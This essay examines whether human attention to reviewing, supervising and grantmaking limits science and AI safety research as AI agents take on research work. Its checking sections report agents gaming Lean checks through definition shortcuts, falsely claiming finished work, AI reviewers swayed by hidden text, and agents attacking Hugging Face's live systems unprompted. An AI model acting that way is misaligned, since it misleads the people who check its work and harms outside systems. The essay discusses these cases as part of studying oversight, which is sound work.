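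Scientists who adopt new tools early may be more ambitious or belong to bigger groups, so we can't assume that AI tripled anyone's output. If it did triple everyone's output, the effect on a field's attention would be worse than hiring three times as many people, because with no new readers, each paper would have a third as many. AI could offset this by helping people read, but much would depend on which papers it showed them. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that search tools such as Google Scholar already direct readers towards well-known papers.

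### Output without progress

The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scientific progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare efforts to speed up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. The bottlenecks they have in mind include scientists' limited attention, career incentives that reward safe papers, and errors that spread because nobody checks the code.

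Evidence that science has slowed comes from several measures. Park and co-authors found that disruptive papers made up a falling share of all papers, while their number stayed roughly constant. They counted a paper as disruptive if later work cited it without also citing the papers it had built on. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries, and those from recent decades seemed about as important as earlier ones, despite the growth in funding and staff. Matt Clancy found that 90% of the prizewinning work in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015.

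None of these measures is very reliable. Citation habits have changed, which could make recent papers look less disruptive than they are. AlphaFold changed how biologists work, yet it doesn't count as disruptive by Park's measure. Nobel prizes now go to older discoveries, which may mean that discoveries have become rarer or that committees take longer to recognise them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such problems. They are confident that progress has slowed relative to the money and people that go into science, but much less sure whether it has slowed in absolute terms.

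Bloom and co-authors measured progress without citations. They compared the number of researchers with results such as the density of computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy, and found that each researcher now contributes much less than before. This is the strongest evidence that more input doesn't bring proportionally more progress, but it does little to explain why. Scarce attention would produce that pattern, and so would problems that get harder as the easy ones are solved. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the second explanation is enough, because new tools and new fields keep bringing more easy problems within reach. The burden of knowledge would also reduce output per researcher, even if everyone had time to read every paper in their field.

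## Research with AI agents and the work of checking it

A funder who wants more research labour can now pay for AI agents instead of finding more researchers. These agents search the literature, write code, run experiments and draft papers with little supervision. If a shortage of attention limits research, agents could ease it by doing some of the thinking, or worsen it by producing more work than people can check.

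*A golden age of science is coming*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, makes the optimistic case. Until this year, it argues, the supply of talented, highly trained people limited science, and expanding that supply lowered the average quality. If agents can do research autonomously, anyone with enough computer chips can have more researchers. But if a person has to check everything the agents produce, that person's time becomes the new limit.

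In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted an early study of AI in materials research. MIT later announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). The study is therefore not reliable evidence, even where other work cites it.

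### Weeks of work and months of review

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, found that agents could outpace them almost immediately. The researchers gave groups of agents a scope, which ranged from one topic to a whole field, along with papers, software and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Most runs used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which were among the most capable public models in September 2026. The earliest runs used the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. At the developers' pay-per-use rates, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

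Within a few weeks the agents had material for 45 papers in optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They had also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments, but no one has carried out any of them. In one run, the agents wrote more notes on the first day than Gusev and Bernal Neira could read in a week.

They estimate that a full review would take months. At an assumed three working days for each of the 53 items, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months. They think three days is more likely too low than too high. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. Their view that most of the rest is solid but ordinary research relies on their own reading, and they say that no measurement supports it.

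If a qualified reviewer costs $100,000 for a year of 230 working days, reviewing everything would cost about $69,000, while producing it would cost roughly $15,000 at pay-per-use rates. A funder could pay for the review if enough qualified people were willing to do it, and optimisation theory probably has more such people than a small, young field does.

The experiment also suggests that some kinds of supervision waste attention. Earlier in 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira built tools that required a person to choose directions and check each result before the work continued. Those tools never produced anything worth judging. The two researchers concluded that their involvement had mostly made the agents stop and wait, though this wasn't a controlled comparison and the models improved in the meantime.

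### How many drafts are worth having

A backlog of unread drafts doesn't mean that agents have failed to save attention. Let c be the expert time needed to check one draft, and p the share of drafts that turn out to be worth having. Then

attention per good result = c / p

Checking the 45 potential papers at three days each would take 135 days. If half are good, the reviewer gets about 22 good papers, at six days of checking for each. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that a typical researcher in these fields publishes a few papers a year, so that would be a very large gain. If only 6.5% are good, she gets about three, at 46 days each, and might have done just as well by writing her own.

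The 6.5% comes from a real case in which Feng and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to screen 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system flagged 212 candidate solutions. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that graders assessed 200 of these and found that 63 were correct but only 13, or 6.5%, were meaningful. This shows that many correct solutions may not be worth having, but 6.5% isn't a forecast for the Purdue drafts, because a set of famous problems differs from an open-ended scope and newer models may do better.

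ScientistTwo, a system Google built for machine-learning research, is at the other extreme. Google's researchers report that it improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems taken from conference papers, at an average cost of about $3,800 per problem in the cases they priced. Nine human reviewers read 33 of its papers and judged them about as good as accepted papers by humans. Google ran this evaluation itself, and every problem came with data and a program that scored the answer.

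### Open questions and unspent budgets

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

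The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers got overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed directions much like the original authors', then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

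Both agents also finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. By the earlier definition, the shadow price of more money for running the model was about zero. The agents lacked research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones without guidance. This is some of the most direct evidence that senior attention can limit research with agents. It would be stronger if Kirgis and colleagues had also had an expert spend an hour redirecting the agents after the first ten hours, because that may not have saved the papers either.

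Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues say they couldn't study more papers because each needed days of expert grading, so the shortage of expert time limited their own research too. When they repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures recurred.

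Both models are already out of date. Scores on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, give some idea of how fast models are improving. Gusev and Bernal Neira list 10% for Opus 4.8, 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 53% for Fable 5.1 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra, though the models' own developers reported the two highest scores. Benchmark tasks such as fitting models and running simulations are closer to the engineering that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment could do than to the judgement they lacked. ScientistTwo also used Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, so a clear measure of success may matter as much as a newer model.

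In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let the agent choose the question as well, giving it only a sentence or two about the research area. In five consecutive runs, all of which he reports, a newer OpenAI model called gpt-6.1-sol chose a question, did the study on a laptop and wrote it up. External AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level, which is usually a lower bar than a main conference. These verdicts are hard to compare with the NeurIPS rejections because the reviewers read only the papers and no original author graded the work.

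The runs that Fujimura used to develop the system may be more informative about human attention. In one run he told the agent to work on computer science, and 7 of its 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. He thinks the agent drew these questions from the limits on its own disk space and running time. For the next run he no longer specified a field, suggested problems in society that open data might help with, and told the agent not to take topics from its own limits. Of the 15 new candidates, 14 concerned such problems. Other instructions changed too, but a few minutes of human thought about direction apparently shaped the rest of the agent's work.

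Laboratories that run physical experiments face the same problem of choice. Buntz (2025), in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, reports that Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist on Google's AI co-scientist team, saw the constraint moving from running experiments to choosing them. AI can suggest thousands of ideas, more than any laboratory can test.

### The time that checking takes back

Most researchers use AI for parts of a project and still run the rest themselves. For *AI in science* (September 2026), Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

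This figure is also fairly good news, though people quote it as a sign of a bottleneck. A scientist who saves eight hours and spends two of them checking still gains six, and the other 54% spend a quarter of the saved time or less. The figure covers only people who think AI saves them time, and they estimated both amounts themselves. Google sells AI systems, so it has an interest in reporting a large saving, though perhaps less interest in reporting that checking takes up so much of it.

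Users describe much the same trade-off. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie spoke to Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle, whom Anthropic had given early access to its research assistant. Lecoq could put together literature reviews far more quickly with it, but the researchers had to check them carefully because it made occasional mistakes. In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) point out that someone who gets 10 to 50 references from a ten-minute search no longer has to select them but still has to read them. They cite evidence that roughly a quarter to a half of the citations given by current models with web search don't support the claims they're attached to, which a reader couldn't tell from a glance at the title.

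Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the largest gain that speeding up one part of a job can bring. If a share w of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/s)

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the rule to biomedical research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. The rest of the time is spent on things like waiting 12 to 18 months for a grant, breeding mice and getting ethical approval.

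Those delays are long, but they take little of a scientist's attention, because she can work on something else while the mice grow. To estimate how much attention agents save, we should apply the rule to a researcher's own hours. Suppose a computational project takes 400 hours of her time, and agents cut the hours she spends on coding and experiments to a tenth.

| Researcher's hours | Without agents | With agents | With agents, and twice as much checking |
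|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and design | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Coding and running experiments | 240 | 24 | 24 |
| Checking and interpreting | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Total | 400 | 184 | 264 |
| Speed-up | | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Even if the coding took none of her time, she could do at most 2.5 times as many projects unless checking or choosing also got faster. In the last column, the extra checking uses up 37% of the time she saved, which would put her among the survey's 46%. The agents would still save her some attention unless checking rose to 296 hours, nearly four times the original amount.

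Human attention can therefore limit research as a whole more, even as each project needs less of it. The researcher in the last column needs a third less attention per project than before, but nearly all of it goes to choosing and checking, so further improvement in the agents' coding would barely help her.

### How a review queue grows

The totals in the table leave out waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, work arrives at random times, one reviewer takes items in order, and the time each review takes also varies at random. If she can clear μ (mu) items a week and λ (lambda) arrive, an item stays with her for an average of

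1 / (μ − λ) weeks

including the review itself. The number of items she has on hand is λ times that. For a reviewer who can clear 10 items a week:

| Items arriving per week | Average time with the reviewer | Average number on hand |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Increasing the number of items from 8 to 9.5 a week, a rise of less than a fifth, quadruples the delay. A reviewer who was coping well can therefore fall far behind after a seemingly modest rise in output. Likewise, with 9.5 items arriving, raising her capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the average delay from two weeks to less than five days. If her capacity stayed at 10 but a quick automatic test rejected a fifth of the items before she saw them, the delay would fall to about three days.

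The Purdue agents were far from this borderline. If they produced their 53 items in four weeks, they averaged about 13 a week. One person who needs three days per item can check about 1.7 a week, so it would have taken eight full-time reviewers just to keep up.

Real backlogs don't grow forever, because people stop reading carefully or stop reading at all. Gusev and Bernal Neira worry that researchers will sign off on work they haven't read, since a signature doesn't show whether they read it. When a result took months to produce, its author had to understand it. An overloaded group can also read only what looks most promising, but then the outcome depends heavily on who or what makes the selection. Zheng and colleagues built a system that drew about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 mathematics papers. Automated grading narrowed the output to 77 results, and experts reviewed 15 of them,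 one of which was already known.

A research group has one option that a journal lacks, since it decides how much agent work to commission in the first place.

### Proof checkers and AI reviewers

All of this assumes that people do the checking, but many expect machines to take over much of it. Mathematicians have had proof assistants for decades. Programs of this kind, such as Lean, check that each step of a proof written as code follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but could not certify it. A computer later checked the proof in full.

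In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about the points where a certain function equals zero. The previous best proof showed that about 42% of these points lie on a particular line, and the model raised this to more than 66%. The new proof passed a check in Lean, and a mathematician then reached the same bound by a different method. In September OpenAI announced that about ten thousand of its agents had taken 88 hours to prove that equations describing fluid flow can break down, and another 17 hours to produce the Lean version. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report. The reviewers still had to confirm, among other things, that the statement checked in Lean was the one OpenAI had announced.

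That kind of mismatch is common. Paglieri and colleagues studied a swarm of research agents in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. In another case, Lean passed a statement about a class of objects that contained only zero, and a human reviewer noticed. Someone therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. Lean makes c in the earlier formula much smaller, but not zero.

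Proof doesn't remove the need to understand a result either. Thang Luong, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, predicts in the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that AI will produce breakthroughs faster than people can review them, causing "proof indigestion". This is the absorption claim again, and a proof assistant can't do much about the problem.

Outside mathematics, the nearest equivalent is a test written in advance. Lotz and Wenzel conclude that agents save the most effort where people can specify the expected behaviour beforehand and test for it automatically, as in much of software development. People then spend their time checking whether the test is the right one, particularly if the agent wrote it. The Purdue agents, for example, built software to certify bounds for 289 optimisation problems and at first reported success on 269. Other agents later found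 that the program had been accepting invalid steps. After repairs, 188 of the original bounds held up, and a new run certified 203.

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can catch problems before people spend time on them. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's collection, agents found and corrected every error the two know of before any person had looked. In Fujimura's runs, a reviewer from a different company's model family recalculated the results of every first draft and found problems of interpretation, which the writing agent then fixed. In the NeurIPS experiment, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agent responded mainly by adding caveats. Screening the papers with those reviews could have saved the experts several days, even if it could not improve them.

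AI reviewers also don't have to be perfect to be better than people. In controlled trials, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had put into manuscripts. But adding more AI reviewers has limited benefit, because those built on similar models tend to miss the same errors. Nine independent reviewers who each miss half of all errors would together miss only one in 512. In a study cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, however, a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about two independent votes, and two independent reviewers with the same miss rate would together miss one error in four. Other research they cite found that models favour their own output and that hidden text in a submission can manipulate them.

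Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore suggest that experts check a random sample of what the AI reviewers accept, publish the error rate and repeat this with each new model. Sampling saves a lot of attention only when there is a lot of similar work. If 3 of their 53 items were badly wrong, an expert would have to read 33 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one in twenty of 5,000 items were wrong, she would have to read only 59 for the same chance. Both figures assume that she recognises every error she reads. If she caught only a third of them, like the better human reviewers in the trials, she would have to read about 180 of the 5,000 items.

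### Checking safety research

A computer can already score the results of some AI safety research. One example is training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which researchers study because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues (2026) had agents look for better ways to do this and scored them by how well the strong model performed. Kirgis and colleagues count this among the tasks that a program can grade, and say Wen and colleagues reported that the agents did better than people who worked on the problem for a limited time.

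Human attention limits work like this much less, since a program can discard thousands of failed attempts for the price of the computing. But an expert still has to judge how far a high score carries over to future systems. A training method can do well on every available test and still fail on a system that is more capable, or that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Agents make that judgement harder when they exploit weaknesses in a test, as the swarm did with its definitions in Lean. Their reports of whether they have finished can also be unreliable. In one evaluation, the best systems completed 20 of 97 full scientific workflows. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that, among the failed runs the researchers examined in one widely used agent program, three quarters ended with a message that the work was complete. A group that used agents' own reports to decide what to read would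 therefore spend much of its attention on the wrong results.

A false positive is also more dangerous in safety research than in most mathematics. If a developer releases a system because of a faulty result, someone may be harmed before anyone finds the mistake. Drug companies face a similar risk. They use language models to draft reports but require a person to check everything before it goes to a regulator, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*.

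Importance is harder still to check. Lotz and Wenzel think that agents can find gaps in the literature and rank them by feasibility, but that no criteria fixed in advance can fully capture how much a question matters to a field or to society. Experts may not be much better than agents at predicting which ideas will work. In an example from Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University drew on decades of experience to choose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, but two of the system's did. This is weak evidence because it covers only five drugs and comes from the company that built the system, but it is a reason to doubt that AI will always lack research taste. Peltz, however, was the one who decided that liver disease was worth the effort.

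The "Missing Junior Loop" described earlier could also leave fewer people able to make these judgements. Google DeepMind suggests that graduate students may need periods of training without agents, which would take experienced people's time now so that there are more capable reviewers later.

Safety researchers who use agents also have to watch what the agents do. In July 2026, about 700 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no person had told them to. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their own agents full access to the machine they ran on, and admit that they thought less about security than it deserves. They recommend running agents on a separate machine with no access to systems that other people depend on. Setting that up takes about an afternoon of somebody's attention, much less than reading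 everything thousands of agents do.

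## What limits the AI safety field, according to those inside it

Most insiders who describe the AI safety field think it lacks experienced people more than money. Nearly all are describing their own organisation's needs, so their reports warrant more caution than the evidence from the Milan court's lottery or the cut-off in Soros's grants.

### How many people and how much money

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who work on AI safety. In May 2026 Marcus Abramovitch suggested there were about 1,400 full-time workers, assuming the field had kept growing exponentially since an estimate from September 2025. He was commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a forum post by Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), a managing director at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. One of Coefficient's grantmakers replied that 1,400 was probably too low, because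 the older estimate undercounted safety staff at AI companies and missed some academics. People who run training programmes speak of a few thousand researchers and a few hundred others. The true number is probably between 1,000 and 5,000, depending mostly on who counts as working on safety.

Donors spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. One donor, Coefficient, gave over $400 million in 2025, a figure it supplied privately, and planned to give more than $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that all philanthropic funding for the field up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion. These figures exclude what AI companies and governments pay their own safety staff.

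A billion dollars is about $714,000 per person in a field of 1,400 people, but only $200,000 in a field of 5,000. Money looks plentiful at the higher figure, while the lower one is close to the cost of employing a researcher. Companies and governments pay many of these people, so the grant money per grant-funded worker is higher than either figure.

Much more could come from Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what the company, its staff and its founders have promised to give to charity.

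| Promised giving | Value at $87.64 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees | About $21 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | About $49 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Pledges by the seven co-founders | About $118 billion | Some from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

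(The share price is the closing price on 23 November. The last three values rescale estimates made at other prices.)

The co-founders' pledges aren't legally binding. The other promises come to about $144 billion, and nobody has said how much of that will go to AI safety. If 5% of it went to safety over ten years, the field would get $720 million a year, less than Coefficient alone planned to give in 2026. Charities for global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for a share of the money, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund outright, so the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum share each year as a charitable foundation does, as The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* points out.

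OpenAI's wealth is just as hard to turn into safety funding. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, held a stake worth about $130 billion in 2025 and has committed $25 billion over an unspecified period. It lists "AI resilience", which includes technical work on AI's risks, as one of three initial programmes, alongside medical research. But the $50 million announced in its *Supporting Communities* (2026) went to 163 nonprofits that work on community services, the arts and local journalism, not to safety research.

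### The same complaint in 2021

By 2021, people in the field were already saying that donors had money for AI safety that they couldn't find a way to spend, and blamed a lack of training, too few research groups, and funders who had no time to vet applicants. A new researcher needs supervision from someone the organisation trusts, which limits how fast the organisation can grow. A new group needs founders with a reputation, because busy funders rely on credentials when they can't study an unknown applicant. The number of groups can then grow only as fast as existing ones train people who leave to start their own.

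Others disagreed at the time. Some wanted funders to back almost anyone honest who wanted to try, since a few projects would succeed and people would forget the rest. Critics replied that the field had no good way to tell mediocre work from good. Researchers in university safety groups said they had no large computing clusters or research engineers, and some of their projects had been waiting for over a year, so more money would have helped them directly.

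The complaint has persisted through a very large increase in funding. This could mean that people are the limit, but managers may also feel short of good staff whatever their budget. It could also take years for money to produce experienced people. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, gives the example of MATS, which began as a side project by students. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first group had five fellows and no permanent staff. It now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Hazell used to work at Coefficient and chose one of its best results, so a typical grant probably did much less.

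### Too few people to supervise

MATS Research, which pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mainly about technical work. The interviewees said a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major obstacle. Even when organizations had money to hire, each senior researcher could mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality fell.

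Organisations respond by hiring people who need very little supervision. A senior researcher with ten hours a week for supervision can take on five people who need two hours each, or one who needs all ten. So a researcher who can already work independently may be a better hire than a more talented beginner, even at a much higher salary.

A bad hire wastes supervision too, so employers prefer candidates they know. Interviewees gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a trusted colleague's recommendation. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Some employers wanted to watch candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship, which is often too short to show who can work without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce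 less research.

Hiring this way makes sense for each organisation, but it could keep the field short of supervisors. Training a beginner takes senior staff time now, and another employer may hire her once she has experience. If every organisation leaves the training to others, fewer people become senior.

Organisers of research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026, which is more than Abramovitch's estimate of the size of the whole field. Some people do several fellowships, so the number of newcomers is smaller. But if even 1,000 new researchers each needed two hours of supervision a week, that would take 2,000 hours a week from senior people, or ten hours each from 200 of them.

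A research manager could take over some of this work, as in the earlier worked example. But organisations say research managers are especially hard to hire, even though a good one needn't be an excellent researcher. They have similar trouble finding senior operations staff, because candidates rarely have both the experience and a knowledge of AI safety. A vacancy outside research can draw hundreds of applications, of which five or fewer meet the basic requirements.

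This part of the shortage looks easier to fix with money. Teaching an experienced manager about AI safety should take much less time than teaching a new graduate to choose good research problems, though nobody seems to have measured either.

Some of the larger organisations that MATS Research interviewed had enough supervisors to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them. AI companies also need engineers who can put safety measures into commercial products, and tend to find them among their own staff.

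The interviewees expected AI tools to make experience more valuable. They said senior engineers notice when AI-written code is poorly designed, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with research taste. This fits the NeurIPS experiment, in which agents did the engineering but failed at the judgement.

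The interviews are better evidence of how a shortage of supervisors works than of how serious it is. MATS chose the organisations, one person conducted and analysed all the interviews, and the report gives his overall impressions instead of counting how many people said what. Few interviews covered policy work. The report doesn't say how much money anyone would have given up for another supervisor. An employer who can't find senior staff at one salary might find them at twice that, but the field would gain nothing if they came from another safety organisation.

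### Money waiting for grantmakers

Funders describe a similar shortage among their own staff. Hazell, who was a grantmaker at Coefficient for two and a half years, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated and recommended AI safety grants full-time. He spent 20 minutes on this estimate and had low confidence in it. If these people distribute $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. He regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that seemed good enough to fund, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

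In his May post, Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned.

These figures give a rough estimate of what another grantmaker is worth. If money is worth a fifth less to the field a year later, delaying $30 million by a year does as much harm as losing $6 million. Coefficient should then be willing to pay far more than an ordinary salary for one more grantmaker. But this assumes that colleagues wouldn't have funded the best projects anyway, and that the extra grants would be as good as the existing ones.

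The blogger Scott Alexander found Muehlhauser's account puzzling and named five organisations, including MATS and the AI testing group METR, that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. He had worked for the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a temporary grantmaker. The Fund's temporary grantmakers investigate applicants for a month or two and then give away millions of dollars, largely on common-sense judgements. Alexander argued that Coefficient could use this method too if it works, and that the Fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

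Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It may want other funders, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.
- It may have uses for more money that Coefficient considers worthwhile, but not as good as other grants.
- It may have found those uses soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every organisation every few months.
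- It may be waiting for a review that nobody has had time to do.

The last two reasons reflect a shortage of grantmakers' attention, but the wish for other funders is about a shortage of money, at least from anyone but Coefficient. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five organisations Alexander suggested, most of them within the past year. Alexander's suggestions total $50 million, 5% of what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026, so they couldn't absorb a large surplus. Still, any that are good grants should take far less work per dollar than starting something new.

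Muehlhauser wants the extra staff mostly for "active grantmaking", in which a grantmaker looks for an important gap, sketches an organisation to fill it and persuades someone to run it. This takes much more time per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for it.

Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. The field has 1,400 workers and about 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. He assumed that an average organisation has about ten workers, so each grantmaker would look after only about three organisations, many of which would just need their grants renewed.

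The Coefficient grantmaker who had questioned Abramovitch's headcount replied that he should compare grantmakers with the people who could work on safety if funded, not with those who already do. The grantmaker added that renewals often include advice on strategy and hiring. Abramovitch was unconvinced and answered that if grantmakers have plenty of money and too little to spend it on, perhaps some of them should do the work themselves.

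We can't conclude much from the ratio of workers to grantmakers, because both numbers are very uncertain. With 1,000 to 5,000 workers and 30 to 60 grantmakers, it could be anywhere from 17 to 167. Even if we knew the ratio exactly, we wouldn't know how much one more grantmaker would add.

A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't scrutinise grants less closely instead of hiring more people to scrutinise them. Hazell answered that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders had already lowered their standard of investigation over the past year. To see when lighter scrutiny makes sense, let w be the share of a grant's value that a funder loses by investigating less, and d the share that the money loses by waiting a year. Giving now produces 1 − w per dollar and waiting produces 1 − d, so giving now is better when

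w < d

If money loses 20% of its value in a year, a funder can waste up to 20% of it through haste and still do no worse than by waiting a year. But some grants do harm. Suppose 90% of the money in a hasty round does as much good per dollar as careful grants, while the other 10% does twice as much harm per dollar as careful grants do good. The round then produces 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per dollar, so waiting a year would be better, since it would produce 0.8. One commenter cited Coefficient's grant to OpenAI as one that looks bad in hindsight.

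The same inequality applies to hiring. Robi Rahman asked why Coefficient didn't offer unfilled jobs to the runners-up. Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but it didn't hire anyone below its standard, partly because managers' time was also scarce. Another reader then posted a rejection email saying that more than 1,500 people had applied for these roles, and took it as proof that the shortage was imaginary.

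Coefficient could be short of suitable people even with 1,500 applicants, if few of them have the judgement it wants. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient had hired several people straight from university who did well, but that it could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Hazell said that a manager can review a researcher's work before anyone relies on it, while a grantmaker's judgement is harder to check quickly and mistakes do more damage. So funders seem to have much the same problem as research organisations, with plenty of beginners and too little senior attention. Rahman replied that Coefficient should therefore hire more managers. Hazell acknowledged that it had probably hired too slowly in the past.

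Aaron Scher thought the argument depended on whether active grantmaking works. If there is plenty of money but few strong applicants, more people to judge applications won't help, and the money might be better spent on ordinary training programmes. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with active grantmaking but gave no numbers. According to 80,000 Hours, Hazell suggested a fellowship to a policy institute, which had considered one before and went ahead after receiving his advice and a grant. This is plausibly a success, but nobody answered Scher's question about how often such attempts work.

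### Who reports which shortage

Organisations tend to report the shortage they deal with. Coefficient was hiring grantmakers when Muehlhauser wrote that the field needed them. People who said the field mainly lacked generalists, such as programme managers and founders, were announcing a programme to train them. They may all be right, since people usually know their own problems best, but none of them compared their shortage with the others'. The MATS interviews are slightly more persuasive, because an organisation that trains juniors has little reason to say that employers can't absorb them.

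The sources also share funders and quote each other. Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another funder, Longview Philanthropy, all support MATS. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's author. Coefficient's current and former staff also supplied much of the guide's evidence. When the guide, Hazell and Muehlhauser agree about grantmakers, their agreement is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than three.

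Surveys of employers also tend to miss people who are short of funding. An organisation needs funding before it can hire anyone, so a study of hiring managers mostly covers groups that already have some. It would leave out someone who took another job after failing to get a first grant.

### Where money is still short

Small new projects can wait three to six months for a funder's decision, according to people who want donors to move faster. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient gave a first grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and a Coefficient grantmaker thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. If the grant had come too late, the founders would have faced a shortage of money and Coefficient a shortage of staff.

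The field also lacks variety among its funders. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of the field's philanthropic funding through 2024, so a project that doesn't suit Coefficient has few alternatives. Even well-funded groups can depend on it heavily. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. New money from Anthropic's staff or the OpenAI Foundation would add variety, but a group that investigates AI companies may lose credibility by accepting it.

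The argument that money is scarce is most convincing for politically exposed work. In the United States, donors get a tax deduction for giving to ordinary charities, which can do only limited lobbying. Groups that lobby freely can't offer that deduction, and large foundations are often wary of them. American law also limits what one person can give directly to a candidate to about $7,000, so a single rich donor can't replace a thousand small ones.

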